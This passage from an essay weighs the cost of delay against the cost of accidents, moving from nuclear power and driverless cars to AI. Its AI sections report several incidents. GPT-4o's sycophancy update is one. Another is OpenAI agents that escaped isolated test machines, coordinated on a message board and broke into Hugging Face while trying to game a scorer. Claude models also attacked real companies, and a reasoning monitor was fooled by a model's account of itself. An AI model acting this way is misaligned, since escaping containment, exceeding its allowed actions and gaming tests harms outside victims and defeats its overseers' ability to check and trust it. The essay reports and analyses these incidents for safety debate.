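Both studies are about the closure of working reactors. Critics of nuclear regulation make the bigger claim that safety rules made new reactors too expensive to build and so kept coal plants running for decades.

The rules explain part of the rise in cost. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined fifty years of American construction data in the journal *Joule* in 2020. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor's hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only one of the reasons. Workers on recent projects also got much less done per hour than the industry expected. It is hard to say how much of the increase regulation caused, because some soft costs come from regulation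 too. When a rule changes halfway through a project, engineers have to redraw plans while crews wait.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Jessica Lovering and two co-authors reported in 2016 that reactor construction costs had fallen in South Korea over several decades while they rose sharply in the United States. South Korea had safety rules too, but it built the same few designs repeatedly. Critics replied that the figures left out interest, a large expense when construction takes a long time, and questioned the Korean data.

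### When an accident causes the delay

Some of the rules that slowed American reactor construction were responses to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The accident isn't known to have killed anyone. Regulators rewrote their requirements while dozens of reactors were still under construction, and those reactors took far longer to finish than earlier ones. American companies didn't start work on another reactor that they would complete until 2013.

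Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany closed its last one in April 2023, twelve years after the Fukushima accident in Japan. These halts lasted for decades, far longer than a license review, which takes years. If a careless builder can stop a whole industry for that long, even someone who only wants speed should care about safety.

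Accidents were only partly to blame for the gap after 1979. American power companies were ordering hardly any reactors by then, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered since 1975. France kept building after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and China resumed approvals within about two years of Fukushima. These cases suggest that an accident can stop a technology for longer than any review would, mainly where its economics or political support is already weak.

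A simple sum shows when a safety check saves time. Suppose that an accident would stop work for L years, and that a check lasting d years lowers the chance of such an accident by r. The check speeds the technology up, on average, when

r × L > d.

If the halt would last 20 years, a one-year check saves time on average when it cuts the chance of an accident by more than five percentage points. A one-month check has to cut it by only about 0.4 points. These figures leave out the harm an accident would do to people.

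An accelerationist could answer that the public made the real mistake, since Three Mile Island killed nobody while coal went on killing thousands. This is largely right about nuclear policy, but a builder who knows that people overreact to accidents has even more reason to avoid one.

### How good is good enough for a driverless car?

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the chief US vehicle safety regulator, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him.

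RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model covers 500 scenarios, which differ in how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every combination of conditions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

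Slightly safer cars would save few lives at first. If they are 10% safer and do 1% of the driving, they prevent about 35 of those 35,200 deaths a year. Cars that are 90% safer and do all of the driving would prevent nearly 32,000. Most of the benefit of early release therefore comes from reaching that later stage sooner, and getting there five years earlier would save almost 160,000 lives. That benefit depends on cars learning faster on public roads than on test tracks, in simulations, or with a human ready to take over. It also depends on people tolerating the cars in the meantime. If cars 10% safer than people did all the driving, they would still kill more than 31,000 Americans a year, and people could hold a company responsible for each death.

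It is also hard in practice to show that a car is 10% safer. At the human crash rates that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, uses for comparison, a company would have to drive about 90 million miles to show a 10% reduction in injury crashes with the usual statistical confidence. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, it would have to drive about 1.6 billion. A regulator who wanted to release cars once they were 10% safer would therefore have to release them before knowing whether they were. Larger improvements can be shown with far fewer miles.

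### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California let two companies, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was expanding quickly and had plans for many more cities. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

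California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it said the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's lack of candor did at least as much damage as the crash, which a human driver had started.

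Waymo, which had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020, kept its permits and went on growing. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
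| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury in a crash with another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 |

The top row counts only three crashes, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, since American drivers would cause only three or four over that distance at the national rate. But the reductions in less severe crashes have held steady as the mileage has grown. Waymo earlier reported 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles, and the latest figures are 93% and 96%.

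Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal law requires and other researchers can download. Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers. Waymo adjusts for this in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. The human benchmark also excludes freeway driving.

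On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and that earlier corrections had not stopped such incidents. Another Waymo was filmed apparently trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company had already halted them in California once that year.

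Two recalls followed, involving 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Federal investigators were also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix.

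Waymo's record supports arguments for both speed and caution. The cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets, so more people die each year that they don't replace human drivers there. Yet after hundreds of millions of miles they still failed in situations that a new driver would handle, which is a reason to expand in steps. Cruise moved faster than Waymo and no longer exists, though two companies are too few to show that speed was the cause, and General Motors might have tired of the losses anyway. Cruise's accident also did far less harm to Waymo than Three Mile Island did to other reactor builders, because California could take away Cruise's permit and leave Waymo's in place.

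### Were the alarms false?

Thalidomide and Fukushima are a poor sample because they are famous cases. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a broader review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a danger that wasn't real. They agreed with the accusation in only four: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, controls on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and measures against a corn blight. They concluded that fear of false alarms was no reason to avoid precaution.

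They judged about a third of the 88 dangers to be real. Some critics had called acid rain harmless, for example, but it had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. The science was unsettled for another third, including cancer from mobile phones. In most of the rest, governments had taken no action, or a rule had dealt with one danger and created another.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted and there was at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the feared harm didn't exist. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed testing precaution against its record but objected to how the researchers had done so in the 2007 journal article behind the review. He argued that they had labeled some risks real based on regulators' own worst-case assumptions or on statistical associations that might not be causal, criteria that a nonexistent danger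 could also meet.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precaution, complained in an article on the Cambridge Network's website that the definition was too narrow and that the review had treated genetically modified crops as an open question. It also brought up the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Hansen and Tickner excluded that scare because no government had acted on it, but the false alarm still did harm, because frightened parents did not vaccinate their children and some of the children caught measles.

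The definition also misses the most common complaint about caution, that it goes too far against real but small dangers. Germany's nuclear phase-out wouldn't count as a false alarm, no matter how many people died from coal smoke, because a reactor accident is a real risk. Neither would a year's unnecessary review of a good drug, since drugs do have side effects. The review is good evidence that critics of precaution often call real dangers imaginary. But its 88 cases came from critics' complaints rather than from a list of all regulations, so four out of 88 isn't a measure of how often regulators overreact.

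### How much of this applies to AI

Regulators of medicines and cars can check a claim of safety against what happens to people. Drug trials count heart attacks among patients, and Waymo's record covers injuries on the streets where its cars drive. Some AI products allow the same kind of check. For example, a hospital can count how many tumors a diagnostic tool misses in a thousand scans. But most evidence about a frontier model's safety comes from evaluations, and nobody has measured how well they predict serious harm later. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently, whereas being in a trial doesn't change how a drug works.

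The finding about pancreatic and prostate cancer also applies to AI in principle. A tool that reads scans where there are no radiologists should face a lower bar than one that replaces good radiologists. But regulators cannot yet calculate the bar for a frontier model in the same way, which would require knowing how often the test passes a dangerous model.

Harm from medicines and cars is also mostly limited to the people who take the drug or are near the crash. Software makes this less true. Every Waymo of a given version runs much the same program, so a fault in one car is probably in thousands, and a popular AI model has the same weakness on a larger scale. In most uses, people can still notice the damage and stop it before it grows very large. The argument about ruin applies to a model that can spread by itself or help someone make a weapon that spreads.

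Products also differ in how completely a company or regulator can withdraw them. Merck could clear Vioxx from pharmacies, and California could close the freeways to Waymo while leaving city streets open. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did on government orders in June 2026, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Even a recall doesn't guarantee a repair, as the school buses show.

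The evidence about delay applies best to AI that already exists. German reactors were running when the government closed them, and Waymo's cars are already safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, so the benefits lost by holding them back are fairly easy to estimate. The same is true of a proven diagnostic tool. The benefits lost by training new models more slowly are harder to estimate, like those of the drugs that companies never developed after 1962, because any estimate depends on a forecast that nobody can check.

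The effect of accidents on an industry probably carries over to AI too, because it depends on how voters and officials react, not on how the technology works. An AI accident might end one company, as Cruise's did, or stop the work of careful and careless companies alike. Much would depend on whether officials could tell careful companies from careless ones, and to do that they would need to know a good deal about how each company operates before an accident happens.

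## Harm from building AI too fast

Anyone who wants to tell careful AI companies from careless ones now has several accidents to study. Safety advocates cite them in support of a charge of blind building, which has five premises:

1. Competition shortens testing, because a company that waits loses customers to one that doesn't.
2. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, so the company doesn't pay for all of it.
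3. Tests miss what matters, so a model can pass them and still be dangerous.
4. Capability grows faster than the means to check it.
5. Some of the harm that more capable models could do would be permanent.

The case for slowing AI development depends mostly on the premise that some harm could be permanent, which is also the premise with the least direct evidence. If companies could always undo the harm, AI would be like ordinary software, which they often ship with faults and fix afterward. People could then reasonably ask for quicker repairs and compensation instead of slower development.

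### Less time for tests

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers days, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation based on eight sources. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI raced to keep its lead.

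Something similar had happened a year earlier. Three people told the Washington Post that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of the GPT-4o model to meet a May 2024 launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, according to the Sun Journal. The tests took a week. A representative of the team that assesses catastrophic risks admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI agreed that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

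Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and shorter tests aren't always worse. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that has tested ten models should need less time for the eleventh. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. The reports are good evidence that testing has been shortened to meet a launch date at least once, but not that any particular harm got through because a test was too short.

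### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then running in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. Researchers call this "sycophancy". One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

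OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The model did well on the company's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, a decision it later described as wrong.

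More time would not have helped much. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so a longer test with more users would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The training had a similar weakness because it rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users, but sycophancy can cause harm without a malicious user.

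OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The fault lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people, though nobody knows the real number. Like most of the Vioxx victims, they would be hard to identify, because people also make bad decisions without a chatbot.

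Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. This is good evidence that tests can miss important problems.

Accelerationists can also cite this case, because within days users exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch. But learning by trial and error worked here under favorable conditions. Users could see the fault, and OpenAI could replace the model because it ran on the company's own computers.

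### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, partly to decide what protections they would need before release. It ran them with reduced safeguards, on computers it believed were isolated from the internet. Agents built on these models got around the isolation, communicated through an improvised message board, and spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

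OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents declined and wrote in their reasoning that it was wrong. But during the busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

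The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of these, and the unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Many agents had already found the expected answers by illegitimate means, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The scorer did not check how answers were found, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

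The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

Isolation was only the first check to fail. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running that software on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. There had also been a warning in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training, but the leaders who handled the next incident didn't know how important this was.

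The next incident is the best evidence of haste. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an investigation the next day and closed one route the agents had used. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests, before anyone in charge understood that agents had been communicating through the service. By that evening the agents had a new message board. OpenAI blames poor escalation for this and doesn't mention competition.

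The outside researchers had only six days on site and did not check OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The researchers wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The case supports two of the premises well. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but was harmed when it failed. And the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only, so a check just before release would never have applied to it. METR had warned about this gap in January 2025, and it may be common. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), two researchers who have written with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say that companies have often not put safeguards in place for internal use.

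### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between the company and the partner that ran the tests.

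In one incident, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's other systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

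Careful validation of the connections would have caught the mistake, and live monitoring might have caught it too. Anthropic had neither. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything.

At first Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures. The models had described their surroundings as simulated, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it carried on unless the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly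 and that its reasoning had been biased toward finishing the task.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The company also ran some newer monitoring software on the records, and one monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Reading a model's explanations is one of the best checks companies have, but it can fail when the explanations are wrong.

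By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, after missing the relevant records in its first search. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The impossible tasks at OpenAI had led to similar problems.

Anthropic's incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's in some ways. Each run involved a single agent, which pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. But although Anthropic's safety practices are among the better documented in the industry, the company did not look for such incidents until an accident at a competitor prompted it to. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

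### Progress at twice the speed

The fourth premise depends on evidence about speed, and METR provided some in November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's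 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible if a faster race is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgment of a few people who saw the data.

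A faster pace is a problem for safety because finding and fixing a fault takes time, and models keep improving meanwhile. Let v be the pace of progress compared with the old pace, and T the time needed to find and fix a fault. By the time the fault is fixed, the frontier has moved on by

v × T.

Anthropic took at least six months to find the January incident. In that time, its models would have advanced by six months' worth of progress at the old pace, or a year's worth at double the pace. To keep up with the faster pace, the company would have to find faults in half the time.

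If AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else, v doubles, T halves and nothing is lost. That may happen when the work is looking for a known fault, which is a well-specified task, the kind on which METR found acceleration. But safety work also includes looking for faults that nobody has thought of, which is not well specified. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no legitimate solution, and it calls designing tests that predict real behavior an open research problem.

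Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the doubling matters more than the attack. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve partly through better methods and partly through more computing power. If computing power grows as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate at which methods improve takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. She then adjusts upward because good ideas get harder to find, and arrives at about ten times the labor.

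Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits, though people aren't reliable judges of their own productivity. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. If the acceleration keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation could fail because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI can make up for it. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

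Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has dramatically accelerated progress, roughly doubling its pace. In a securities filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed it had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

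### The accelerationist reply

An accelerationist can accept nearly all of these facts and still reject the charge. Nobody was hurt in the break-ins. Amodei, who cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down, grants that the economic damage was minimal. The models had their usual protections turned off and were taking tests that told them to attack computers. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's ordinary settings and instructions could make its models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. On this evidence, the products people use were much safer than the headlines suggested.

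The companies also fixed problems they found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and it paused some training while it strengthened security. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

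Wildavsky would have recognized this pattern, in which building agents revealed particular faults that years of thinking about misaligned agents had not. OpenAI's accident then led Anthropic to discover its own. Even Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Someone could make the same argument today about next year's models.

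Accelerationists also worry that limits on releasing models could delay access for people who defend computers. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the limits the government requested for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 required approval for each customer. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the first approved. Anthropic's models got into real companies through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the hospital's staff could use a capable model to find and fix similar ones. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as the ones in its incident. Attackers could then use those models without anyone's permission while some defenders were still waiting for access to better ones.

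### Why small incidents may not stay small

The point about defenders holds for the release of finished models, but it has little to do with these break-ins, which happened inside companies or their partners' test systems. Monitoring every internal test would not take a tool away from any hospital. Slower training would eventually delay better tools for both defense and attack.

The claim that use reveals faults depends on somebody noticing them. The delay varied a great deal:

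| Fault | Began | Developer understood it | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 2025 | April 2025 | about 2 days | Early use and users' complaints |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet | May 2026 | July 2026 | about 8 weeks | A team saw it in May, but a security alert in July led to the investigation |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | July 2026 | about 9 days | Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew the cause |
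| Anthropic's first three incidents | from April 2026 | July 2026 | up to 12 weeks or more | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | at least 6 months | Anthropic found records that its first search had missed |

People noticed GPT-4o's fault almost at once because millions were reading its answers. Hardly anyone was watching the agents, which took only about two days to go from their first exposed Hugging Face credentials to control of several groups of the company's servers. Learning by trial and error is much less safe when a mistake can grow for weeks before anyone learns from it.

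The small damage is reassuring only if whatever kept it small will last. Amodei argues that it was small because the agents' abilities were limited, and that a more capable group, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

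The expected damage is the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage it would do. The newer Claude models were about 2.7 times less likely than Mythos 5 to do something severely harmful in Anthropic's imitation, so an incident that did three times the damage would cancel out the improvement. OpenAI's ordinary protections achieved a much larger reduction, of more than a hundredfold. But suppose an incident like the one at Hugging Face costs $1 million and a future one would cost $100 billion, which is less than Amodei fears. The damage would be 100,000 times greater, so even if the chance were cut to a hundredth, the expected damage would be a thousand times as large.

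Those dollar figures are illustrative, and Amodei's forecast is one person's judgment. He runs a company whose own models were involved in these incidents and whose competitors would have to slow down too. The calculation also leaves out the better tools defenders will have in a year. Still, some people with no stake in OpenAI's sales were worried. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI itself doubts that the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

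None of the incidents caused permanent harm on a large scale. Stolen data can't be made secret again, but a company can change its passwords and rebuild its servers. OpenAI still controlled the model behind most of the attack and could lock it away, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere. The fifth premise therefore remains a forecast, but a plausible one, because the agents were able to break into other companies' computers and did so. A model that used the same skill to spread copies of itself would be much harder to stop.

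The break-ins are stronger evidence for using known safeguards than for slowing down. OpenAI already had monitoring software and could have run it on every test, and Anthropic could have checked whether its test machines were online. Such precautions take little time. The argument for slower training relies more on Anthropic's failure to detect Mythos 5's recklessness before release, and on METR's evidence that companies will have less time to find the next fault of that kind.

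Amodei made his forecast in September 2026, so the period he was worried about runs from March to September 2027. If nothing on that scale happens by then, his warning will look less convincing, but people will still disagree about whether the danger was exaggerated or the new safeguards worked.

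## Staged release and conditional limits

A developer can prepare for Amodei's forecast without knowing whether it is right. It can release each model in stages, so that problems appear while few people are using the model. It can also commit to adding safeguards or stopping if a model reaches a stated level of danger. The developer can start either practice without a new law or an agreement with competitors, though competition makes both harder to keep up.

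### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fairly convincing English. The company published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

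Many researchers dismissed OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 as hype. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Others complained that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claims about a model they couldn't use. Defenders replied that somebody would eventually build a model that really was dangerous to publish, and that OpenAI was practicing for it with GPT-2, when mistakes would do little harm.

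OpenAI built a detector that could recognize about 95% of the full model's text, and by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also learned how short a lead can be when, in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was harmless, but the case for staged release as practice never depended on the model being dangerous.

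People could keep whatever OpenAI published, so the company could delay a release but not reverse it. In 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model. This allowed OpenAI to watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

In 2019, OpenAI used staged release to explain why it was holding back GPT-2. By 2023 it was calling its approach "iterative deployment" and using it mainly to explain why it released models. It argued that people and governments adjust better to a series of somewhat stronger systems than to one enormous jump, and that developers learn things from real use that no laboratory test would reveal. In a 2025 statement of its safety philosophy, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a single leap.

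### When early releases teach the right lessons

Iterative deployment applies Wildavsky's idea of small trials to AI. It works only if people can survive the faults of early systems and if those faults resemble those of later systems.

A smaller first group limits the damage, but it may also miss the fault. If a fault seriously harms a share q of users, the chance of seeing at least one case among n users is

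1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model has a fault that harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only a 10% chance of producing a case. A trial with 300,000 users has a 95% chance and would harm about three people, compared with 5,000 if a company released the model to 500 million users at once. Someone also has to connect the harm to the model. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group first and mainly learned that they liked it.

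For most faults, it is tolerable for three people to be harmed before the fault is found. But if a single case could be an engineered epidemic, the developer has to find the fault before the first stage of release.

The other condition, resemblance, is harder to check in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. A limited group of staff tried it and saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused their access and built new tests from the failures. Staging worked here because few people had the model, but experience with earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for this one.

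People also use later systems differently. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to push people to take humans out of the loop as soon as those humans stop being useful. If so, a few years' experience with supervised chatbots will be weak evidence of how unsupervised agents will behave.

Faster progress weakens the resemblance further, because each release is a bigger step from the last. Releasing more often would make the steps smaller but leave less time to learn from each one.

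### How a conditional limit works

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* sets out the basic mechanism. A company names a dangerous capability before any of its models has it, tests its models for it, and commits to specific safeguards if one of them shows it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must be prepared to pause release or development.

For biological weapons, for example, the dangerous capability might be giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make one. Testers can compare how far people get with and without the model. The safeguards would include filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. If the filters don't work, the company doesn't release the model. If the model would be dangerous even inside the company, the company may have to stop training too.

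Conditional limits appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks no model will ever reach the threshold loses almost nothing by accepting them. Suppose each of a company's new models has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a year's work would make a dangerous model safe. Delaying every model would hold each one back for a year. If the company instead delays only the models flagged by a test that catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones, it will delay 17% of its models. The average delay across all models will be about two months, and the company will still remove 80% of the danger.

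The benefit depends on how well the test detects dangerous models. If models learn to recognize the test and it catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, the average delay hardly changes, but more than half of the danger remains. Even without deception, test results can become harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

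The mechanism has worked at least once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related capabilities, so it added filters and tightened security.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

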